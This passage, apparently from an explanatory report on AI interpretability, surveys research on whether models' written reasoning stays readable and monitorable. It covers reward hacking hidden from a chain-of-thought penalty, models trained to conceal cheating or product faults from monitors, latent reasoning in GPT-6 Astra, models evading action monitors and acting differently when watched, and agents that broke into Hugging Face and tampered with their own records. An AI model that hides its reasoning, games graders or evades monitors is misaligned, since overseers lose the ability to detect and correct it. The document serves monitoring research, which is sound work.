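A model that decides only through named concepts cannot use machine-only concepts (M − H). A chess program restricted to a beginner's list of concepts would count the value of its pieces and reject AlphaZero's queen sacrifice. A bank might welcome such a limit, because it has to give customers reasons for its decisions. In science, the limit would exclude the knowledge people most want from the machine.

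Supporters of these models reply that researchers can discover concepts first and name them afterwards. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) did this with an image model. De Santis and colleagues cite the chess grandmasters as a reason to start from what a model has learned. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of concepts that the model was never explicitly trained to learn, including British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and text with broken characters.

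The reply answers the complaint that people must think of every concept in advance. It is weaker on M − H, because people already understood British spelling and broken characters and had only left them off the list. The naming process favours concepts that people already understand. GPT-4.1 has to describe each feature in existing words, and the new layer then learns from labels based largely on that description, so it may lose whatever the words leave out. Madsen and colleagues go further by defining a concept as something a domain expert could recognise in a text, which excludes machine-only concepts.

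If Steerling has any machine-only concepts, they are in its unnamed part or in the remainder. Researchers can start with the unnamed part, because they can see how much each unnamed concept contributes to an answer and collect the passages where it is most active. They could then use those passages to teach people the concept, as Schut and colleagues did with chess positions, and name it once people had learned to recognise it. Until then, developers must choose between removing the unnamed parts, which makes the model weaker, and keeping a model that people can only partly read.

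Sparse weights avoid this choice because nobody specifies which concepts the network must use. A person can trace a connection between two neurons without having a word for either, but still has to work out what the neurons represent. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

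## Training written reasoning to stay readable and informative

A language model that reasons in writing already has one part people can read, its chain of thought. But if reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, nothing in the training keeps the writing readable. Developers have tried rewarding or penalising the writing itself. One such reward kept it readable but slightly reduced accuracy. One penalty, applied by accident, taught a model to take shortcuts without mentioning them.

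### A reward for staying in one language

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model it had trained almost entirely by rewarding correct final answers to teach it to reason. The model's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from about 16% to more than 70% during training. But the model's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages such as Chinese and English.

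For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a second reward:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the reasoning

DeepSeek added a second reward to the one for a correct answer, equal to the fraction of words in the reasoning that are in the user's language. If a user asks a question in English and 150 of the 200 words in the reasoning are English, this second reward is 0.75. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a correct answer with half its reasoning in Chinese earns 1.5 points in total. That is less than the 2 points for a correct answer reasoned entirely in English, but more than the 1 point for a wrong answer reasoned entirely in English.

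The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that the reward slightly reduced performance. In a test on a smaller model with 7 billion weights, language mixing got steadily worse without the reward and stayed under control with it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, but programming scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek-R1 was also trained on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning before reinforcement learning began, so its clearer writing isn't due to the reward alone.

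This legibility tax is small because the reward is easy to satisfy. It counts words regardless of their meaning, so a list of random English words would score 1.

### English words with unclear meanings

A model's reasoning can become unreadable even when it is written in English. Arun Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 reasoning models and found that reinforcement learning often made their reasoning illegible to people and to AI monitors, even though their final answers remained clear. Claude models were the exception. Legibility was worse on harder questions. When Jose made a model rely on only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts helped it answer correctly. But when a model tried the same question repeatedly, its less legible attempts were no more likely to succeed.

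Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has read an unusual amount of this text through a collaboration with OpenAI. *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("People find AI harder and harder to understand"; Techno 之王, 2026) summarises a podcast interview in which Schoen lists words that became far more common during training than they are in ordinary English, including "craft", "vantage", "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade". Schoen estimates that these words have something close to their normal meaning about a third of the time, and that their meaning is otherwise too vague to determine. "Craft", one of the clearer cases, seems to mark the point where a model stops analysing and starts composing its answer, as in "let's craft message to final".

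Schoen argues that models develop a kind of shorthand, as people do in notes to themselves, because nothing in the training pushes the reasoning towards standard English. The words resemble the neologisms that Hewitt and colleagues added to Gemma, except that nobody chose them or has a set of examples showing what they mean. A reader who assumes the dictionary meaning may misunderstand the model without noticing. Schoen's figure of one-third is an informal estimate. It would be useful to know whether other readers, or other models, agree about what the words mean in context.

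Most users never see a model's raw reasoning, because many AI products show a summary instead. The same article describes a paper that compared the raw reasoning with the summaries for several leading models and found that the summaries made the reasoning sound nicer. One model wrote that a task was annoying, but its summary replaced this with excitement about a challenge. A summary like this is easier to read than the original but less faithful to it.

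### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

In October 2026, Google disclosed that during one of its training runs it had accidentally applied a penalty for *reward hacking* to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score by exploiting a weakness in the grading instead of doing the task. A typical example is a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results.

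The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
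| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the number rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them. The number of shortcuts it did not mention would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen by only about a tenth, from 89 to 80. Anyone who tracked the vocabulary alone would have seen a 61% drop and concluded that the model was behaving much better.

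In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the grader, the amount of writing about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from only one pair of runs. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this kind of penalty backfires. An honest attempt at a programming task passes the tests 50% of the time, and a shortcut passes 90% of the time. A pass earns 1 point, and the grader subtracts 1 point whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

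| Attempt | Average reward without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With the penalty, honest attempts earn more reward than openly discussed shortcuts, as the developer intended. But unmentioned shortcuts still earn the most, so training favours them over both. This can happen without the model intending to deceive. Like the people who label the SmartVault's camera footage, the grader can only judge what it can see, and training rewards whatever looks good to the grader.

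In 2025, OpenAI proposed grading only outputs and leaving the reasoning alone, after it found that training against a monitor of the reasoning could lead models to hide bad behaviour from the monitor. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training on outputs alone can still obscure the reasoning, for two reasons. A model that learns to make its outputs look safe may start to make its reasoning look safe too. And because a model writes its answer after its reasoning, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper proposes a remedy for each.

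### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) write in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that the leading developers now avoid putting direct pressure on the style or content of a model's reasoning. The researchers think this defensive approach can be combined with one that improves *monitorability*, meaning how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and other evidence. An obvious method would be to reward the model whenever a monitor judges it correctly, but they cite earlier work in which this produced limited and inconsistent gains. This method also requires developers to know in advance what bad behaviour to look for.

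They reward the reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, whatever that output is. The measure is *mutual information*, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

X is the prompt, Z is the reasoning and O is the output. H is uncertainty in bits, calculated as in the circuit-testing task. Suppose a model answers yes or no to a question equally often, so a reader who has seen only the question faces 1 bit of uncertainty. If reading the reasoning lets the reader predict the answer with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the reasoning has supplied 0.53 bits of information. If the reasoning fits either answer equally well, it supplies no information about the answer.

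Nobody can calculate this exactly for long texts, so Anwar and colleagues estimate it from a group of attempts at the same prompt. Each attempt consists of some reasoning and the output that followed it. The model itself calculates how likely each output would have been after every piece of reasoning in the group:

reward = [log P(output after its own reasoning) − log(average P(output) over all the reasoning in the group)] ÷ length of output

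Suppose the group in the yes-or-no example contains two pieces of reasoning, one that makes "yes" 90% likely and one that makes it 10% likely. Each output is one token long, and the logarithms are base 2.

| Output | Probability after its own reasoning | Average probability | Reward | How often this happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one its reasoning favours | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 90% |
| The other one | 0.1 | 0.5 | −2.32 | 10% |

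The average reward is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits, the same as before. The model loses much more reward when its output contradicts its reasoning than it gains when the two are consistent.

One of the two restrictions added in the full method caps the reward within each group of attempts at the level that three-quarters of them fall below. The model therefore gains nothing by making its most informative reasoning even more informative, so training focuses on improving reasoning that tells the reader little.

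The other restriction deals with private codes. A model could raise the mutual information by deciding that some harmless phrase now means "no", which would help the model's own calculation of the odds but no human reader. The researchers therefore limit how far the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning can move from those of the original model. They measure the change with the *χ² divergence*, which is usually defined as:

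divergence = (sum over possible outputs of p_new² ÷ p_old) − 1

If the original model answered "yes" 90% of the time after certain reasoning and the new one does so 95% of the time, the divergence is 0.03. If the new model does so only 10% of the time, reversing what the reasoning implies, the divergence is 7.1. The researchers allowed a divergence between 0.4 and 1 in their experiments. This penalty lets the model change its reasoning as long as the same reasoning still leads to similar outputs, whereas the penalty on natural language autoencoders kept the text itself close to an earlier style.

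The training uses no labels for good or bad behaviour and no verdicts from a monitor. It therefore doesn't teach the model what any particular monitor flags, but the model could still become hard to monitor.

### Repairing three damaged models

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor, each for a different reason.

**Reasoning that was too short.** They had trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning, which is cheaper to run but leaves out steps. A language model scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, and the researchers took the geometric mean, so reasoning with a 4 for legibility and a 1 for coverage gets a 2. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48 as the reasoning got shorter. The new training recovered part of this loss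 and kept most of the savings in length:

| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Savings in length kept |
|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The model was trained on science questions from the same collection as the first test, so the fall from 56% to 24% shows that the benefit is smaller on other kinds of problems. The original damage was also small, about 0.3 points out of 4. Simply rewarding longer reasoning worked about as well in this experiment.

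**Reasoning that concealed cheating.** The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to write programs that passed the tests it was shown and to keep a monitor, which read only its reasoning, from noticing any cheating. They then tried to reverse the effects of this training. In the table, a hack is a program that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones.

| Training | Hacks | Correct programs | Hacks the monitor caught | False alarms |
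|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (damaged model) | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Mutual information without the limit on outputs | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

Out of every 100 programs, the damaged model wrote about 85 hacks that the monitor missed. After the full training, that number fell to about 17, mostly because the model wrote fewer hacks. The monitor still missed more than 60% of those that remained. Without the limit on outputs, the model wrote almost no hacks, but it also lost much of its ability. About two-thirds of its programs were neither hacks nor correct.

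Rewarding a model for informative reasoning makes it cheat less. Anwar and colleagues distinguish *revelation*, where the model behaves as before but its reasoning now shows what it is doing, from *replacement*, where it switches to different reasoning that leads to different behaviour. To see which had happened, they gave the repaired model's reasoning to the damaged model, and vice versa. The damaged model could already write correct code when given the right reasoning. The training had mainly made that reasoning more common.

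**Reasoning shaped by documents about monitoring.** The third model was a version of GPT-OSS-120B that Haskins and colleagues had designed to conceal product faults from customers. It had also been given invented documents describing a monitor that would read its reasoning and have the model shut down if it planned to conceal anything. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, but the model began to hide its plans while still denying faults.

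In conversations about faulty products, this model denied the fault 55.6% of the time, and a monitor caught 39.5% of the deceptive replies. After the new training, the model denied the fault 24.5% of the time, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the deceptive replies. The original GPT-OSS-120B denied it only 0.7% of the time, so the retrained model was much easier to monitor than before but still far less honest than the original. Without the limit on outputs, the denials stopped. The limit probably prevented further improvement in this case because it preserved the habit the researchers wanted to remove.

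The method also helped undamaged models. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model on three sets of harmful requests, then had a monitor read the start of its reasoning and predict whether the answer would be safe. On a measure where guessing gives 50%, the monitor's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on one set and by about five points on each of the others. The reasoning became shorter, so extra length can't explain the gain. Accuracy improved partly because the model less often wrote a plan to comply with a harmful request and then gave a safe answer.

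### Informative reasoning that misleads

Mutual information measures how closely a model's reasoning and output are statistically related, regardless of what the words mean to a person. If a model always argued for the opposite of its yes-or-no answer, its reasoning would still supply the full 1 bit, but a reader who took it at face value would be wrong every time. The same researchers had already proved in February, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), that mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for a monitor to succeed.

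The limit on outputs discourages new codes of this kind. But because it compares the model with its own starting point, it would also preserve any code the model already had. If "illusions" and "marinade" have settled private meanings in a model's reasoning, this method would not push the model to replace them with plainer words. Developers would also need something like DeepSeek's reward, with a better test of readability than counting words.

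A model could also score well by stating its answer early without explaining it. If the bank's system began its reasoning with "refuse the loan", a reader could predict the decision without learning the reason for it. Anwar and colleagues checked for this by deleting copies of the answer from the reasoning, and the monitorability scores hardly changed. They also found that training made the reasoning match the output more closely, both for the programs and for the customer-service replies. Before training, the programming model often described a general solution and then wrote code that contained only the expected test results. Cutting the reasoning short also had more effect on the outcome after training in those two cases, but not in the experiments on harmful requests, so the evidence for improved faithfulness is mixed.

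The scale defines full legibility by what an unaided person can understand, but no people scored this reasoning. The main judge was GPT-5.6-Luna. Two other language models gave similar results when they scored the same science reasoning, so the results are not a quirk of one judge, though all three could share a blind spot. Kirchner and colleagues found that writing solutions for a small model also made them easier for people to check, which gives some reason to hope that people would find this reasoning more legible too. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the gains survive further training or a model that adapts to avoid detection. Extending the method to agents that take many steps would take much more computation, because the model would have to score many more alternatives.

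### Testing whether reasoning leaves out what mattered

Researchers can test faithfulness by adding something they know will influence the answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a note claiming that an expert favoured one option, and looked at cases where the model switched to that option. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign that the hint had influenced it.

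These models are old now, but later ones have similar gaps. Techno 之王's article describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Fable cheated fairly often and was the least likely of the models tested to mention it. Schoen also reports that models early in training write a lot about their grader's preferences. Later they stop, although their behaviour follows those preferences even more closely.

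Another kind of test uses a model's internal activations to find when it settles on an answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, applied it to nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each step of the reasoning, they converted the activations into probabilities for the next word, as the network's last layer normally does, and counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 30%. They then checked whether the written reasoning had stated that answer yet. A model that commits at step 2 of 5 but writes the answer at step 5 scores 40%, because its activations and its written reasoning agree only at steps 1 and 5.

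The average score was 61.9%. In 58.0% of about 168,000 mismatches, the internal answer had stopped changing but the model was still writing as if it were working the problem out. When Li and colleagues replaced the text at such steps, the accuracy of the final answers hardly changed.

The study is good evidence that much written reasoning comes too late to affect the answer. It is weaker evidence of how often reasoning is false, since a student who sees the answer early and then writes out the working has not misreported anything. The scores are also hard to interpret. On one set of questions, three sizes of the same model scored 0.90, 0.19 and 0.90. It seems unlikely that the middle one is so much less faithful than the others, and part of the gap may come from the measure.

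Anwar and colleagues' third test, which Du and colleagues had developed, measures whether adding a passage of reasoning changes the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B wrote at least one such passage in 41.9% of its attempts at the difficult science questions. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B did so in 15% of its attempts at ethical dilemmas. In the remaining attempts, either the reasoning changed the probability through many smaller steps or the model would have given the same answer anyway. Training for mutual information raised these figures to 45.5% and 18.0%, increases small enough to be due to chance.

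### Reasoning on hard tasks

The most encouraging results come from problems that a model cannot solve without writing out its reasoning. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, discusses an experiment in which researchers asked two Gemini models to answer difficult science questions while disguising the subject of their reasoning. Neither model could fool the monitor without becoming significantly less accurate. A model can easily use a hint without mentioning it, but it has more trouble leaving out a long calculation when the later steps depend on the earlier ones.

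Monitors also do better when they can read a model's reasoning than when they see only what it does. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds this across a broad set of tests, and finds that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. It describes the leading models as generally but not perfectly monitorable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. A monitor can be useful even when the reasoning often leaves things out, because one incriminating sentence may be enough to start an investigation.

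By contrast, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that reasoning is consistently less monitorable on harder tasks, although rewarding answers a program can check sometimes makes it more monitorable without anyone intending it. Jose found that legibility was also lower on harder tasks. Li and colleagues found that the internal answer and the written one tended to match least where reasoning improved accuracy most.

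These findings are compatible, because a model may be unable to solve a hard problem without writing out its reasoning, yet still write reasoning that is hard to follow or lags behind the answer it has already reached internally. The METR result concerns whether a model can hide reasoning it needs, while the others concern how much a reader learns from reasoning that nobody asked the model to hide. On hard tasks, therefore, the reasoning is most likely to contain the information that matters to an overseer, but extracting it also takes the most work. The volume of text adds to that work. According to Techno 之王, a single evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute produced about 100 million tokens of reasoning, and the evaluators had to use a model to pick out the important passages.

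The models in the METR discussion date from 2025, and later ones have more control over what they write. Anwar and colleagues cite Google's finding that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can withhold information when told to. Its openness is partly a tendency that further training could strengthen or destroy. The protection that comes from models needing to write out their reasoning also weakens as they learn to solve harder problems without doing so.

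## Reasoning that is not written down: GPT-6 Astra and newer models

Language models write out their reasoning partly because they can't solve hard problems any other way. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) explains this in terms of *working memory*, a place to keep intermediate results for use in further reasoning. The position paper, by researchers from several organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also warns that this dependence on written reasoning might not last.

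In a transformer, information moves only upwards through the layers. While the model processes a token, layer 30 can use what lower layers have computed about that token and earlier ones. Layer 1 can't use what layer 60 has computed unless the model writes a token, which the software then feeds back into layer 1. A longer prompt doesn't let the model do more steps in sequence, because every token in it passes through the same number of layers. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, has to pass through the chain of thought.

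Suppose a model has 60 layers, each layer can do one step of a calculation, and a problem takes 300 steps in strict order. The model has to go through its layers five times and write down four intermediate results. With 120 layers it would need to write down two, and with 300 layers it would not need to write down any.

The argument implies a limit on how many steps a model can do in sequence without writing, but the model can still do a great deal of work in parallel in a single pass. The writing also doesn't have to be readable, since a private shorthand would work equally well as memory. The argument therefore applies to long, sequential tasks and gives no assurance about short ones.

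The paper asked developers to study how to preserve readable reasoning and to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's code of practice has since called for developers to file this information with the AI Office, which oversees the largest models in Europe.

### Passing activations instead of words

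In *latent reasoning*, a model passes activations to itself instead of words. One design feeds the last layer's activation back in where the next token's embedding would normally go. Another, called *recurrent depth* or a looped transformer, runs the same text through some of the layers several times before the model chooses a token. In the 60-layer example, running all the layers five times would let the model finish all 300 steps without writing anything. Researchers call reasoning done mostly without words *neuralese*.

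Developers have an obvious reason to want models to reason without writing their reasoning down, because activations can carry far more information than words. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits, while an activation made of 5,000 16-bit numbers takes up 80,000 bits. A network can probably use only a small part of that space, but even that would be far more than one word can hold. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, adds the commercial reason that recurrent depth gets more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model. The extra loops take computing time, but they reuse the same weights.

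In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed experts for the UK AI Security Institute and found that they disagreed about whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning.

### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information published *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*. The article described a new technique that improved Astra's performance but would make less of the reasoning in Astra and similar models visible. The technique was recurrent depth. The article's source did not think this was necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself.

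Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt was mainly concerned that once a company gets a small amount of looping to work, it can easily add more, until the model does nearly all of its reasoning in activations.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-wrote the 2025 position paper, answered within hours. He wrote that the depth of calculation in OpenAI's current models, Astra included, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. As Hashim explains, GPT-4 could not do much in one step, so a model at most twice as deep still has to write down much of its reasoning. Some of the people who had been most alarmed said the news was better than they had feared.

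The reply rules out neuralese, but Astra could still leave more of its reasoning unwritten than earlier models did. In the example above, doubling the depth halved the number of intermediate results the model had to write. The comparison with GPT-4 doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models. Its *system card*, the safety document published with the model, reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability, as The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* noted. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Monitorability fell partly because Astra writes less, which leaves a monitor less to read.

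The cause of the decline remained in dispute. OpenAI attributes it to a jump in intelligence. The company says that the architecture contributed little and that it put no direct pressure on the reasoning text, a mistake Anthropic had reported making. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, collects the statements on both sides and doubts that capability explains everything. Its author expected, based on Astra's general ability, that the model could solve maths problems of roughly five to nine minutes' difficulty without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate before release was about 30 minutes.

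The post also points out that OpenAI's explanation would be worse for everyone else if true, because OpenAI could remove an architectural feature from its next model, but no developer is going to make its next model less intelligent. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI has not published Astra's design and does not let the public run the model with its written reasoning switched off.

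### Two things that make reasoning harder to read

Two months later, OpenAI published a broader investigation. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), dated 10 November, studies two properties that researchers can measure more easily than monitorability itself:

- **No-CoT capability** is what a model can solve without a written chain of thought (CoT). The more it can do this way, the less it needs to write.
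- **CoT controllability** is how far a model can shape its written reasoning on request, for example by leaving out a certain word. A model with good control could in principle leave out whatever a monitor is looking for.

The study links no-CoT capability to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure progress at this stage by *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(next token))

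P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives two such tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, which means it was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that predicts text better has a lower perplexity. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing their reasoning down, and that some changes to a model's architecture also improve this unwritten reasoning.

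Models probably learn to reason without writing it down partly because people often leave out their working in the text that models learn from. To predict the number after "17 times 23 is", a model has to reach 391 in a single pass, so training on prediction rewards calculation that isn't written down. If this explanation is right, developers can't easily avoid the effect, because they are trying to make models better at prediction.

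Later stages of training, both reinforcement learning and training on data written by other models, can increase controllability. OpenAI calls the two properties imperfect proxies, but concludes that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

### From 1.7% to 60.9% in two generations

In March, OpenAI had been much more optimistic about controllability. Its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, by Korbak and three colleagues, described a test with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or leaving out a keyword that the problem made hard to avoid. The score was the share of reasoning texts that followed the instruction.

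The researchers tested 13 models, which scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them they were being monitored raised the scores only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control declined as models reasoned for longer. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, control also fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

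OpenAI began to report controllability for each new model as an early warning, and the warning came within six months. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card's figures for reasoning of between 750 and 1,250 tokens, which appear in the second column here:

| Model | Followed the instruction | Implied tokens per slip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | about 250 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | about 550 |
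| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | about 2,000 |

The last column is a rough calculation that treats every text as 1,000 tokens long and assumes a model is equally likely to slip at any token. The chance of getting through n tokens without a slip is then e^(−n/k), where k is the average number of tokens per slip. On this assumption, Astra slips about eight times less often than GPT-5.5 Thinking, a smaller change than the rise from 1.7% to 60.9%. By the same formula, Astra would have less than a 1% chance of following an instruction throughout 10,000 tokens, so long reasoning would still be hard to control.

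Comparing texts of equal length may understate the change in another way. Astra needs fewer tokens than Sol for the same problem, so 1,000 tokens of Astra's reasoning can cover a harder problem than 1,000 tokens of Sol's.

Reinforcement learning reduced control in OLMo in the March results, but it can increase control according to the November study. Korbak has said that Astra's control grew during its reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models. The results may differ because the two kinds of training are very different. OLMo practised mathematics, where the wording of the reasoning doesn't matter. Pachocki says that OpenAI's newer models learn in more complex settings, in which their reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. A model that learns to word its messages carefully may well also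 become better at controlling the wording of its reasoning.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, a study by Xiong and colleagues, makes this explanation more plausible. It found that the early gains in monitorability from reinforcement learning are not universal and depend strongly on the training data, including how diverse it is. There may be no general answer to whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning easier or harder to read. The dependence on data is mildly encouraging, because developers can change their training data more easily than they can give up capability.

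All of these tests measure how well a model follows a request. A model that can leave out a word when told to may never do so unprompted, and OpenAI says that an ideal test would use models that already had bad aims. OpenAI also found that Astra became somewhat less monitorable when asked to, but asking it to be more monitorable had no effect.

### The UK AI Security Institute's measurements

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests many leading models before release, has tracked the same properties across developers and published its results on 2 December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

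To measure reasoning without text, the researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. They rated each problem's difficulty by how long a strong student in mathematics competitions would need to solve it. According to a summary by the Chinese technology site ifeng Tech, Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best of the models tested earlier.

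Ward, Gould and Cairns Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, had estimated that the length of tasks that models can complete without written reasoning doubles roughly every year. At that rate, going from 6 minutes to 40 would take about 2.7 years. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but Astra is clearly far ahead of the trend.

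The estimate may be too high. When the Institute tested Astra before its release, it warned that it had had little time for the work and that the model might have seen some of the problems during training. Even 20 minutes would still be more than three times the previous best. It is even less certain that the result applies outside mathematics. A mathematical problem comes with everything needed to solve it, so the result doesn't show that Astra could silently plan a task that takes days and depends on what happens along the way.

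When Astra solves a 40-minute problem without writing down its reasoning, people who hope to learn from it miss a chance to see how it did so, even if nobody suspects it of wrongdoing. Written reasoning, like a student's working, would show them how to approach the next problem. Astra can write an explanation afterwards, but that explanation may not describe the method it used.

The Institute also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had trouble doing it over tens of thousands of words, which fits the rough calculation above. The report has no figures on how often models do such things in ordinary use, without explicit instructions.

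Monitoring only a model's actions is also getting harder. In a simulated test, recent models evaded one such monitor more often than earlier models had, though it still caught nearly all of the attempts that needed the most complicated actions. Some models behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them. The Institute still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

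### The case for keeping reasoning in words

The most practical argument for limiting latent reasoning comes from an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt, who took part in an outside investigation of the incident, says that the investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought and still found it tricky to understand so many agents. The agents had also tampered with their own records. Greenblatt argues that if they had been able to reason at length in activations, they could have constructed a false account of events without leaving signs of it in their chains of thought.

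*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), published in the journal Lawfare, draws on the Hugging Face incident and a series of similar ones to make a legal case that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, so developers should not give up scrutability to gain capability. A log of actions can show that an agent copied a password, but the agent may have done so by mistake, on someone's instructions or as one step in a plan. The law often treats these cases very differently, and written reasoning is the most direct evidence available to a court or regulator for telling them apart.

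Another reason is that latent reasoning would make it easier for models to develop machine-only concepts (M − H) and would remove one of the places where people might notice them. Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, expects that models able to reason privately for any length of time would learn to use concepts that people fundamentally don't understand. A model that has to write its intermediate results as tokens must use a vocabulary that came from people. It can change what the words mean, as OpenAI's models seem to have done with "marinade" and "vantage", but a reader at least starts with something familiar. In latent reasoning, the model feeds activations straight back into the network, and an activation can be any list of numbers.

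A company that holds back alone may lose to one that doesn't. Korbak would like the leading developers to promise never to train a large recurrent model that nobody can monitor. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wants them to agree on shared limits. Pachocki goes further, calling for mandatory safety standards enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. OpenAI's own commitment is weaker. In the system card, it promises not to accept a further decline beyond "a limit" without new ways of showing that a model is aligned, but it gives no number for the limit.

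Agreements of this kind need measurements that outsiders can check. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers give third parties access to the reasoning text and publish four indicators:

- **naturalness**, or how close the text is to ordinary language
- **faithfulness**
- **detection**, or how much misbehaviour a monitor catches
- **uplift**, or how much the reasoning text adds to what the monitor would catch anyway

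If a monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful actions without the reasoning and 85 with it, detection is 85% and uplift is 25 percentage points. Uplift is the most useful of the four indicators for judging how much readable reasoning helps, because detection can stay high even when the reasoning text becomes useless. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish some of the indicators, but none publishes all four.

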